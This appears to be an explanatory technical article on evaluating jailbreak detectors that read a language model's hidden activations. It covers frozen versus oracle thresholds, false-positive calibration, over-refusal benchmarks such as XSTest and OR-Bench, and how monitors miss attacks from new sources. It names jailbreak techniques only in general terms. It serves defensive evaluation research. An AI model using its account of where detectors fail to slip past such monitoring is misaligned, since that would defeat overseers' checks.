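# Frozen and oracle thresholds in the evaluation of jailbreak detectors that read hidden activations

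## How a detector's score becomes an alarm, and what freezing the threshold means

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks attach a string of odd characters to a harmful request, while others translate the request into Zulu, split it into harmless-looking pieces or phrase it persuasively. One defence is a detector, a program that scores every incoming prompt and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold. Evaluators freeze the threshold when they choose it on other data before scoring the test prompts. If they instead fit it to the test prompts, it is called an oracle threshold, because it relies on knowing which prompts are jailbreaks, which nobody knows when a detector is in service. Switching between the two can change the reported error rates by tens of percentage points,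 even though the detector stays the same.

### From hidden activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them using the preceding tokens as context. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Qwen 2.5 32B, from Alibaba, has 64. The vectors inside the stack are the model's hidden activations. They never appear in the output, but they contain a good deal of information about the prompt. An activation-based detector, or probe, is a small classifier that takes them as input instead of the text.

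One reason to read activations instead of the text is that they may retain traces of harmful intent after an attacker has reworded the prompt, as Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AUROC*. Another reason is cost. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that screening Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate, smaller model adds about 25% to the cost of running it, whereas a probe reuses computations the model already performs.

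The simplest probe is linear. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) sets one out step by step, a probe named PRISM that screens for instructions with dangerous physical consequences as well as for ordinary textual jailbreaks. The program runs the prompt through the language model and takes the activation vector at one chosen layer. It rescales each number in the vector, using means and spreads computed on the training prompts. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With h for the rescaled vector, w for the weights and b for the constant:

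score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

PRISM raises an alarm when the score is 0.5 or higher. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to prompts labelled harmful and low scores to prompts labelled harmless.

A prompt has many tokens and therefore many vectors at each layer, so the designer has to choose a way of pooling them. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens works badly on long prompts, because the other tokens outweigh a short dangerous passage. One of their alternatives scores each token separately, smooths the scores with a moving average and keeps the highest value. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, pools by taking the largest value of each coordinate over the first 64 tokens. He gets the weights w without training a classifier, by subtracting the mean vector of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones and scaling the difference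 to length one. His score skips the squeezing step and so has no natural scale. He used one rule to set the threshold for each model, and it came out at 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 66.4 for Mistral 7B, so a raw score of 20 would raise an alarm on Llama but not on Mistral.

### What the threshold decides

A threshold determines two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of attacks that don't; many papers report its complement, the detection rate or true-positive rate (TPR). Raising the threshold can only lower the FPR and raise the miss rate, so moving it can't improve both. Evaluators commonly choose a maximum FPR, such as 1% or 5%, and set the threshold to meet it.

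The allowed false-positive rate is low because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors for AI agents, argues for this reason that only performance at low false-positive rates matters when a detector screens everything an agent's tools return. At a 5% false-positive rate, 10,000 harmless prompts a day would produce 500 false alarms.

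A third measure, AUROC, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area covers all false-positive rates, including those at which no operator would run a detector. Cunningham and colleagues considered AUROC unreliable for their purpose and measured the area on a logarithmic scale between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. This version still only ranks detectors and can't be used to choose a threshold.

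### Over-refusal sets and attack sets

A false-positive rate can be measured on any set of harmless prompts, but some harmless prompts are much harder to classify than others. Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, each a single English question written by hand, with 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others involve a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), a video game, a definition or a historical event. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, made with minimal edits to the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

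XSTest was built to test chat models rather than detectors. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Researchers evaluating probes later used the safe prompts as difficult harmless inputs. There are only 250 of them, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.4%. By Schwarz's calculation, a detector with no false alarms on XSTest could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5% on prompts of that kind.

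*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but were judged harmless. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests in ten categories, then rewrote each into five prompts meant to be safe but sound dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. A hard subset contains around 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

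The labels are imperfect. Cui and colleagues estimate that a prompt which passed the vote has a 1.8% chance of being toxic, assuming that a tenth of the prompts were toxic beforehand. If so, a flawless detector would flag those toxic prompts and show a false-positive rate of nearly 2%, so a 1% budget can't be verified on this set. The hard subset may well contain a larger share of mislabelled prompts, because selecting prompts that models refuse also selects toxic prompts that they were right to refuse.

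Such benchmarks are not interchangeable. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the same group of language models refused the prompts in each, and found average refusal rates of 6% for OR-Bench, 12% for XSTest and 40% for their own collection. A chat model's refusals are only a rough guide to a probe's alarms, but a false-positive rate means little without the name of the prompt set. Cunningham and colleagues included OR-Bench among their harmless test prompts and expected false-positive rates on it to be much higher than on ordinary traffic.

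Attack benchmarks supply harmful requests, either in plain words, as in the widely used AdvBench, or in the form of a jailbreak. Tehabsim and colleagues group their attack prompts into twelve families, each made by one method.

An over-refusal set contains no attacks, so it yields only a false-positive rate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes this explicit for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model will read. The detection rate is undefined on the benchmark's set of difficult harmless prompts, and the false-positive rate is undefined on its set of disguised attacks. Either rate is easy to perfect alone. A threshold above every harmless score gives a false-positive rate of zero, but the detector may then catch no attacks. A false-positive rate on XSTest is therefore informative only if the evaluator chose the threshold without using XSTest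 or also reports misses at that threshold.

### Four jobs for data

Labelled prompts do four jobs in the making and testing of a probe. They fit the weights, they select the layer, they set the threshold, and they test the result. How two of the studies divided the work shows that the jobs need not each have a separate set:

| Job | Schwarz | Tehabsim and colleagues, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the weights | 100 harmful AdvBench and 100 harmless Alpaca requests | 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts |
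| Select the layer | a further 100 and 100 from the same sources | five-fold cross-validation on the same 1,600 prompts |
| Set the threshold | the 100 harmful prompts used to select the layer | 200 curated harmless instructions, or about 1,000 harmless prompts from real users |
| Test | 320 other AdvBench requests, XSTest's 250 safe prompts, 450 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests | separate harmless prompts and twelve attack families |

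Five-fold cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts, trains on four and scores the fifth, then repeats until every part has been scored. PRISM's layer is chosen by the same procedure, but its threshold of 0.5 is set without using any data.

The prompts used to set the threshold form the calibration set. They should be separate from the prompts used to fit the weights, because a classifier tends to separate its own training prompts better than new ones, and a threshold based on those training scores will be wrong for new prompts. The threshold is frozen if the calibration set is also separate from the test prompts, and an oracle if it is not.

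### Frozen thresholds, two oracles and recalibration

With a frozen threshold, the evaluator fixes the value on other data and applies it unchanged to the benchmark. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors that read text, sets each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of ordinary harmless prompts stay below, then uses that threshold on every other test distribution. *SALLIE* (2026), which describes a detector that reads hidden states, selects thresholds on validation data and reports the resulting error rates on the test set. The false-positive rate that a frozen threshold produces on new harmless prompts is the realised rate, and it can be far from the budget. Schwarz's transfer tests fix the weights, the layer and the pooling as well as the threshold. This practice is stricter and better, because an evaluator who freezes the threshold but picks the layer by its test results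 is still using the test labels to tune the detector.

Freezing a threshold guarantees only that the benchmark did not influence it. The threshold may still be a poor one, for example because it was chosen on unrepresentative prompts or left at a default of 0.5 that nobody calibrated.

There are two kinds of oracle threshold, which papers seldom distinguish. A budget oracle sets the threshold to meet a false-positive budget on the test set's own harmless prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this for its detection rates at 1% FPR, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors and that a deployment would have to pick the threshold in advance. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is a more complicated case. It combines three warning signals, any of which can raise the alarm, and sets a threshold for each on 450 harmless prompts from XSTest and a general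 instruction set. A 5% budget per signal gives a combined false-positive rate of about 14%. Dividing the budget by three guarantees a combined rate of at most 5%, but only on the 450 prompts used to set the thresholds.

Evaluators often use a budget oracle without saying so. For example, when they read a detection rate "at 1% FPR" off the test set's ROC curve, they use the test's harmless prompts to determine which threshold gives that FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses both kinds of threshold. It fixes one on validation data for its main scores but takes its low-FPR detection rates from the ROC curve.

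An accuracy oracle uses all the test labels, harmful and harmless, to pick the threshold with the highest accuracy or F1 on the benchmark. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. *AgentRedBench* (2026) says it avoids such an "oracle-optimal sweep" by choosing the threshold that maximises F1 on validation data and then freezing it. A budget oracle and an accuracy oracle can choose very different thresholds, because the first accepts any number of misses to keep false alarms at the agreed level, while the second balances misses against false alarms according to the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the benchmark. Shire and Kim, who built an oracle to find the lowest possible false-positive rate, had to exclude thresholds at which the detector caught fewer than half of the attacks.

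In held-out recalibration, the evaluator resets the threshold on some prompts from the target distribution and tests on others. The threshold is therefore neither frozen nor an oracle. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrate on one part of their real-user prompts and test on another. Schwarz cross-validates on his matched pairs, always keeping both members of a pair in the same fold. An operator could copy either procedure after collecting and labelling some prompts from the target distribution, but could not copy an oracle.

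Recalibration also helps explain an oracle gap, the difference between the results at the oracle threshold and at the frozen one. Part of the gap arises because the new prompts score differently from the calibration prompts. Another part can arise because the oracle threshold is fitted to chance features of the test sample, a bias that grows as the sample shrinks. Resetting the threshold on held-out prompts by the same rule recovers only the part due to the shift in scores.

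### A worked example

Suppose that a probe's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for ordinary calibration prompts, 2 for the harmless prompts of an over-refusal benchmark, and 3.5 for attacks. The probe looks excellent when we compare attacks only with ordinary prompts. Allowing false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts sets the threshold at 1.645, where the probe misses 3% of attacks, and the AUROC is 0.99.

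The evaluator then applies the same probe to a benchmark with equal numbers of over-refusal prompts and attacks. The frozen threshold of 1.645 is below the average over-refusal score, so 64% of those harmless prompts raise an alarm. The accuracy oracle sets the threshold at 2.75, halfway between the two mean scores, where both error rates are 23%. A budget oracle with a 5% false positive rate sets it at 3.645, above the average attack score.

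| Threshold | Value | False positives | Misses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 5% budget on ordinary prompts | 1.645 | 64% | 3% | 66% | 0.86 |
| Accuracy oracle | 2.75 | 23% | 23% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Budget oracle, 5% on the benchmark | 3.645 | 5% | 56% | 70% | 0.86 |

The AUROC is 0.86 in every row because the scores are the same. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random over-refusal prompt, and the difference between those two scores has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. A paper could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 64%, 23% or 5% for this probe, depending on the threshold. The frozen threshold is 11 points less accurate than the accuracy oracle, and all of that gap comes from the shift in the harmless prompts, because the example uses exact distributions rather than samples. Recalibrating to a 5% budget on a large held-out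 set of over-refusal prompts would put the threshold close to 3.645 and miss just over half of the attacks, as the budget oracle does.

The accuracy oracle also depends on the mix of prompts. With nine harmless prompts for every attack, the threshold with the highest accuracy rises from 2.75 to about 4.2. The false positive rate falls to 1%, but the detector misses 76% of the attacks. Its accuracy is 91%, compared with 90% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

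## Rules for setting a threshold in advance, and what they guarantee

The frozen threshold in the worked example, 1.645, came from a distribution whose exact shape we knew. A real evaluator has to set the threshold from a few hundred or a few thousand calibration scores. The rules for doing this differ in which error they control, and all of them control it only for prompts like those in the calibration set.

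### Four ways to choose the number

The first rule uses harmless prompts alone. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, a prompt x has a score s(x; R) that depends on the detector's reference set R, the labelled prompts against which it compares x. With a harmless calibration set C and a false-positive budget α, the threshold is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x; R) : x in C}),

the value that a share 1 − α of the calibration scores do not exceed. The detector raises an alarm when s(x; R) > τ. In practice the evaluator sorts the m calibration scores from highest to lowest and takes the r-th, with r close to αm. For a 5% budget and 200 prompts, the size of Tehabsim's curated calibration set, that is the tenth largest score. (Software packages interpolate between ranks differently, which can move the threshold by about one rank.) Attacks play no part in the rule, so the miss rate is whatever it turns out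 to be.

The second rule fixes the detection rate instead of the false positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold at a low percentile of the scores of harmful calibration prompts, for example τ = Q₀.₀₅, so that about 95% of such prompts raise an alarm. Schwarz sets his thresholds this way, at the fifth percentile of 100 harmful requests; their results on over-refusal prompts are covered under the transfer tests below. This rule doesn't limit the false positive rate. In the worked example, the fifth percentile of the attack scores is 1.855, and at that threshold 3% of ordinary prompts and 56% of over-refusal prompts raise an alarm. The rule suits an operator who fears misses more than false alarms, but attackers choose their own prompts, and a detection rate fixed on plain harmful requests may not hold for disguised ones.

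A third approach chooses the threshold together with other settings. *SALLIE* compares a prompt with the k reference prompts whose activations are most similar at each layer in a range, and scores it by the share of those that are malicious, averaged over the layers. It tested all 175 combinations of five values of k, five ways of compressing the activations and seven layer ranges. For each combination, it picked the threshold that had the lowest miss rate on validation data while keeping the false-positive rate on that data at or below 0.1%. It then kept the best combination.

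The last rule is a fixed default, such as PRISM's 0.5. That value makes sense if the score s is an accurate probability, if false alarms and misses are equally bad, and if attacks are as common in traffic as in training. Suppose training used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but attacks make up a share π of real traffic. We must then multiply the odds s/(1 − s) by π/(1 − π), by Bayes' rule, so a prompt is more likely than not to be an attack only when s > 1 − π. The threshold should therefore be 0.9 if one prompt in ten is an attack, and 0.999 if one in a thousand is. A probe trained on a couple of thousand prompts is unlikely to give accurate probabilities that close to 1.

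A threshold set by a false-positive budget does not depend on how common each class is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a study of text classifiers, gives a numerical example. When the class to be flagged becomes twice as common as the other, this threshold stays at 1.65, while the threshold that maximises accuracy drops and its false-positive rate rises to 26%.

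Some papers also reuse a default threshold from an earlier paper, which doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. When SALLIE's developers tested JailGuard, a detector that alters each input eight times and compares the model's responses, they kept the thresholds from its original paper. With those thresholds, JailGuard flagged 8% of harmless texts and 13% of harmless images.

### What a finite calibration set guarantees

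Of the four rules, the first has the cleanest theory. Take a probe whose weights and layer are already fixed, and let the m calibration prompts be independent draws from one population of harmless prompts. For each prompt, let q be the share of that population with a higher score. If scores are continuous, q has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1: 5% of prompts have q below 0.05, 20% have q below 0.20, and so on. The calibration set therefore supplies m independent uniform numbers. The highest score has the smallest q, so the r-th largest score has the r-th smallest q, and that q is exactly the false-positive rate of a threshold placed there. It is at most a if at least r of the m uniform numbers are at most a, which gives

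P(FPR ≤ a) = Σ C(m, j) aʲ (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from r to m.

This is the Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with mean r/(m + 1) and variance r(m − r + 1)/((m + 1)²(m + 2)). The formula doesn't depend on the language model or the shape of the score distribution, so it holds for any probe, even one that can't tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the result to activation monitors on AI agents.

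With m = 200 and r = 10, the true false-positive rate has a mean of 10/201, or 5.0%, and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It varies because the calibration set is drawn at random. Two teams that follow the same rule with different samples of 200 prompts get different thresholds, and neither knows its threshold's true rate. That rate falls between 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of draws, and is above 5% in 45% of them. Tong, Feng and Li object to the plain quantile rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) because a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on the sample often lets it exceed the limit in the population.

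Their remedy is to demand a confidence level. The evaluator picks a tolerated probability δ of exceeding the budget, often 5%, and requires

P(FPR ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The evaluator uses the largest rank r that satisfies this condition, because it gives the lowest threshold and so the fewest misses. For 200 prompts and a 5% budget, r = 5. The table compares the two choices of rank for this budget. The certified rank keeps the true rate within budget with at least 95% confidence.

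| Harmless calibration prompts | Rank for 5% on average | Standard deviation of true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 5% | Certified rank | Average FPR at certified rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd | 2.8 points | 43% | 1st | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5th | 2.1 points | 44% | 2nd | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10th | 1.5 points | 45% | 5th | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 50th | 0.7 points | 48% | 39th | 3.9% |

Collecting more prompts reduces how far the plain rule overshoots its budget, but not the chance that it does, which approaches one half. With the certified rank, more prompts let the evaluator aim closer to the budget. To be confident of staying under 5%, the evaluator has to aim for 1.7% with 59 prompts but can aim for 3.9% with 1,000.

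Below 59 prompts, no observed score will do. The safest candidate is the largest calibration score, r = 1, and its false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m calibration prompts miss the top α of the population. This has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. If that is still above δ, every lower threshold is worse, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. The minimum is therefore

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

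an inequality also given in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019). At 95% confidence it requires 29 harmless prompts for a 10% budget, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, use looser defaults, with α and δ both at 10%, for which 22 are enough. (This literature also speaks of an "oracle threshold", but means the one a statistician would set if the true distribution were known. It is the target of the calibration, and has nothing to do with test labels.)

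By this standard, Tehabsim's 200 curated prompts are enough to certify a 5% budget but not a 1% one. Setting the threshold at the second largest of 200 scores gives a true rate of 1.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the rate exceeds 2.3% in about one draw in twenty. Their sets of about 1,000 real-user prompts are large enough for 1% if the threshold is the fifth largest score rather than the tenth. Tehabsim and colleagues use the plain quantile and do not claim certification, so this is not an error, but a realised rate of 2% from a 1% threshold set on 200 prompts could be due to chance alone.

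A certified false-positive rate does not limit how many attacks the detector misses. The guarantee holds however few prompts the probe was trained on, but a badly trained probe misses more attacks at the certified threshold.

Searching over settings weakens the guarantee, because the derivation assumes the score was fixed before calibration. If an evaluator tries 175 settings on the calibration prompts and keeps the one that looks best, it may look best by chance. The simplest fix is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and the threshold on another. An evaluator who has only one set can divide δ by 175, which raises the minimum for a 5% budget only from 59 prompts to 160.

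### Ties

Many scores are discrete. For text, SALLIE's tuned detector on Google's Gemma-3 uses three neighbours in each of 17 layers, so its score is a count out of 51 and can take only 52 values. The chosen threshold, 0.61, corresponds to 31 malicious neighbours out of 51. Thousands of prompts share those 52 values, so it matters whether a prompt with exactly 31 raises an alarm.

Suppose that 4% of harmless prompts score above the threshold and another 8% score exactly on it. The false-positive rate is 4% with the strict comparison, score > τ, and 12% with the non-strict one, score ≥ τ. Gao shows that the Beta bound still holds under the strict comparison when scores tie. Scores equal to the threshold aren't flagged, so ties can only make the true rate lower than the formula gives. Under the non-strict comparison the bound can fail. Probes with continuous scores can also produce ties. If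 a program stores the sigmoid score σ(u) as a 16-bit number, everything above about 0.9998 rounds to 1. The most suspicious prompts then become indistinguishable, although a low false-positive budget requires separating them. Comparing u itself with the threshold avoids this.

For one small model, SmolVLM2, SALLIE kept the k, compression and layer range chosen on other models and adjusted only the threshold. No permitted threshold kept the false-positive rate on text within the 0.1% limit. SALLIE raises an alarm when the score is at or above the threshold, and the threshold cannot exceed 1, so a prompt that scores exactly 1 always raises an alarm. The validation set held 14,292 harmless texts, so the limit allowed 14 false alarms. At least 15 harmless texts must therefore have scored 1, which means that all 36 neighbours of each, three in each of 12 layers, were malicious. SALLIE reports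 the least bad threshold as a diagnostic. On the test texts, it gave a false-positive rate of 2% and missed 81% of attacks. A full search found settings for SmolVLM2 that met the limit, with one false alarm in 600 test texts, but they still missed 60% of the attacks.

### When the test prompts come from elsewhere

The guarantees above all assume that calibration prompts and future harmless prompts are independent draws from the same population. Prompts that share an origin are not independent. For example, 300 OR-Bench prompts made by rewriting each of 60 toxic requests five times may count as far fewer than the 299 independent prompts that a 1% budget needs.

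A change of population is worse because it removes the guarantee entirely. The Beta distribution describes the share of the calibration population above the threshold, but the share of another population above it can be anything from 0% to 100%. More calibration data doesn't help. In the worked example, the evaluator knew the distribution of ordinary prompts exactly, and the frozen threshold still failed on over-refusal prompts.

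SALLIE's test results are a good illustration because the calibration set was so large. The harmless validation texts were 14,042 exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. The harmless test texts were 200 prompts from each of three other sources. On Gemma-3, the fully tuned detector, selected under the 0.1% constraint, raised 36 false alarms on these 600 texts (6%). Sampling error cannot explain this, because a validation rate of 0.1% on 14,292 independent prompts would put the true rate on prompts of that kind below 0.3%, even after allowing for the search over 175 settings. The test prompts differed from the validation prompts, and the false alarm rate depended on the source. It was 7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 11% on the instruction set Dolly, and zero on the hotel reviews.

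On Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, the same procedure gave 3 false alarms in 600 texts but 49 in 460 images, or 11%. Here the search seems to have done harm. For images it settled on a threshold of 0.06, so that an alarm needed only about 6% of the neighbours to be malicious. This was safe on the 1,000 harmless validation images and unsafe on the test images. The version with settings carried over from other tuning, and only the threshold adjusted, used 0.68 and raised no false alarms on the same 460 images while missing 2.5% of the attacks. (Zero in 460 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, so a test of this size cannot confirm a 0.1% budget.)

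The competing detectors in the study mostly did worse under the same 0.1% rule. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, flagged 33% of the harmless test texts. EEG-Defender, which compares hidden states with an average harmful and an average harmless one, flagged 77%, and PIShield, a linear probe, flagged all 600. The last two were at a disadvantage because SALLIE's developers used the validation set to fit PIShield's weights, choose its layer and set its threshold, and also to compute EEG-Defender's averages. Part of the failure may therefore come from using the same prompts for several purposes, and the study has no run that separates this effect from that of the change of source. HiddenDetect, under the same constraint, flagged only 2%.

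These figures show how little we can infer from a validation constraint about performance on a new source of prompts, and I would not read them as a ranking of detectors. *SALLIE* correctly describes the 0.1% as a criterion for selecting configurations, with no guarantee at test time.

### Conformal calibration on known attacks

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that builds guarantees from ranks, states the quantile rule differently. It gives each new prompt a p-value,

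p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (m + 1),

and raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. With 200 calibration scores and α = 5%, an alarm requires that at most nine of them are as high as the new score. That happens exactly when the new score exceeds the tenth largest, so without ties this is the earlier rule with r = 10. The guarantee is that a harmless prompt raises an alarm with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets. It needs only exchangeability, which means that the calibration scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence does not suffice for the 95% confidence statement.

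Calibration data can also be attacks instead of harmless prompts. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use attacks in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* to test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known source, meaning an attack method applied to a given model. For each of K known sources, they compress a new prompt's hidden activations to at most 32 numbers and measure how far the result lies from that source's mean, adjusting for the spread in each direction. They then rank this distance among the distances for held-out prompts from source k to get a p-value, p_k. A small p_k is evidence that the prompt did not come from source k.

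The detector Persist-3 averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts, separately for each source. It then takes the smallest of the K averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the recent prompts, and raises an alarm if this minimum stays at or above the threshold for three prompts in a row. It uses the minimum because a stream from source 1 will look nothing like source 2, so a detector that reacted to any one small p-value would raise an alarm on familiar attacks.

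Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources. They choose the smallest value from a grid fixed in advance that raises alarms on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of validation streams that switch from one known source to another. In their main comparison, the threshold was 2.556. For a familiar source, −log p averages about 1, while 2.556 corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 sustained over ten prompts.

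Persist-3 was tested on four language models, with one of eleven attack methods hidden at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and any switch of source came at prompt 501. Persist-3 raised no alarm on any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source and raised one on 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources. It detected 46% of switches to the hidden source, with a 95% interval from 34% to 63%. Another detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream and adds a safety margin to each p-value. It also raised no alarm on the single-source streams, and it detected 65% of switches to the hidden source. Without the margin, it detected 72% but raised 8 alarms on the 1,835 single-source streams.

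The frozen threshold kept the false alarms it was designed to limit well within the caps, but Persist-3 did not flag more than half of the new attack streams within 500 prompts. Across the eleven hidden methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known source, so a new method that resembles an old one tends to go undetected. A second split of the same data, with the threshold reset by a similar rule on shorter streams, gave 10 alarms on 2,425 familiar streams and a detection rate of 41%. Qian and colleagues call the original evaluation exploratory because they designed it after seeing earlier results on hidden sources.

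Qian and colleagues derive a formula that bounds the false-alarm probability, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee a preset rate for a threshold picked on validation data. Every prompt in these streams is an attack, so a false alarm here means mistaking a known attack method for a new one. The results don't measure how often harmless users would set off the detector.

The experiments also showed that calibration streams must be as long as the streams in deployment, a condition that single-prompt tests can miss. With its threshold fixed, SR-DKW raised alarms on none of the familiar streams of 40 prompts, 3.5% of those with 200 and 15% of those with 1,000. For Persist-3, which looks back over only 12 prompts, the rate rose from 0.05% to 1%. A third method, CUSUM, met both caps on short validation streams but raised an alarm on 99% of test streams that only switched between known sources.

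Adding the source detector to an existing filter modestly increased the share of attacks blocked. In a replay of 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded, the MTK filter blocked 40% on its own and 47% when every prompt after a Persist-3 alarm went to stricter review. For Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the share rose from 30% to 37%. Both increases are calculated on the assumption that the stricter review always stops the harmful response.

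### What to freeze besides the threshold

A threshold is a number on a scale defined by the rest of the detector. If any of the following changes after calibration, the old threshold is no longer valid.

- The layer, or range of layers. SALLIE's search on Gemma-3 chose the first 17 layers for text and the last 17 for images.
- The token pooling. SALLIE reads the activations of the last token. Averaging over all tokens instead moved its false-positive rate on text from 6% to 86% on Gemma-3, and from 0.5% to 83% on Phi-3.5.
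- The score direction, meaning whether high or low values count as suspicious. An evaluator who finds an AUROC of 0.2 on the test set and flips the sign reports 0.8, and has used the test labels to do it.
- The reference set, along with any random seed that selects it or trains on it. Since R enters both the score and the threshold, Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrate whenever they change it. The seed alone can matter a great deal: for RCS-KCD, a detector in the SALLIE study that learns a projection of the activations, three training seeds gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 on the same texts.
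- The preprocessing, which includes the chat template around the prompt, any compression of the activations, and the means and spreads used for rescaling. Recomputing the means and spreads on the test prompts would shift every score.
- The comparison rule, > or ≥. Gao's threshold file originally recorded the non-strict version, and he switched to the strict one after the test. No decision changed, because no test score was exactly equal to a threshold. With SALLIE's 52 possible values, it might well have been different.

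## Theory and published protocols: what happens when test labels choose the layer or the threshold

Evaluators may be tempted to choose the layer or threshold using the test benchmark, because its labels show which choice works best. How much this improves the result depends on the size of the test set, the number of options tried and how much the test prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

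### Noise and shift

Suppose first that the labels choose only the threshold. Write Â(τ) for the accuracy measured on the test prompts at threshold τ, and A(τ) for the accuracy on an unlimited supply of prompts from the same sources. The frozen threshold is τ_f, the accuracy oracle τ̂ maximises Â, and τ* maximises A. Averaged over many test sets of the same size, the oracle gap is

E[gap] = (E[Â(τ̂)] − A(τ*)) + (A(τ*) − A(τ_f)).

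The two brackets are the two parts of the gap described in the first section. The first is noise from picking the highest random peak in a finite test set's accuracy curve. The second comes from the shift in scores and any flaw in the original calibration.

In the first section's worked example, the first bracket is about 2 percentage points with 100 over-refusal prompts and 100 attacks, 0.5 points with 1,000 of each, and 0.1 points with 10,000 of each. This noise falls roughly as n^(−2/3), while the second bracket stays at 11 points however large the benchmark is.

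A detector with no signal has a true accuracy of 50% at every threshold on a balanced test, so the second bracket is zero and any gap is noise. With 100 prompts of each kind, the accuracy oracle still averages about 54%. If the evaluator can also decide afterwards whether high or low scores count as suspicious, the average rises to about 56%.

The part of the gain that comes from fitting noise in the test set disappears on the next batch of prompts, even if they come from the same source. The part that comes from adjusting to a shift in the prompts is a real improvement, but an operator gets it only after recalibrating on prompts of the new kind.

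### The best of 32 layers

AUROC escapes the threshold problem but not the layer problem, since each layer gives a different set of scores and therefore a different AUROC.

Take a probe with no signal, so that harmful and harmless prompts have the same score distribution at every layer. With n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful test prompts, its measured AUROC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

√((n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 n₀ n₁)).

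With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the AUROC of a useless layer has a standard deviation of √(201/120,000), or 0.041. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. An evaluator who tests 32 independent useless layers and reports the best should therefore expect an AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041, or 0.585. The best of the 32 exceeds 0.6 about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a single useless layer.

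This gets worse if the score direction can also be chosen freely, because the search then covers deviations on both sides of 0.5. The expected maximum rises to 0.596.

| Test prompts of each kind | Standard deviation of AUROC | Best of 32 useless layers | The same, with free direction | One useless layer: accuracy at oracle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.620 | 0.636 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 54% |
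| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.508 | 0.510 | 50% |

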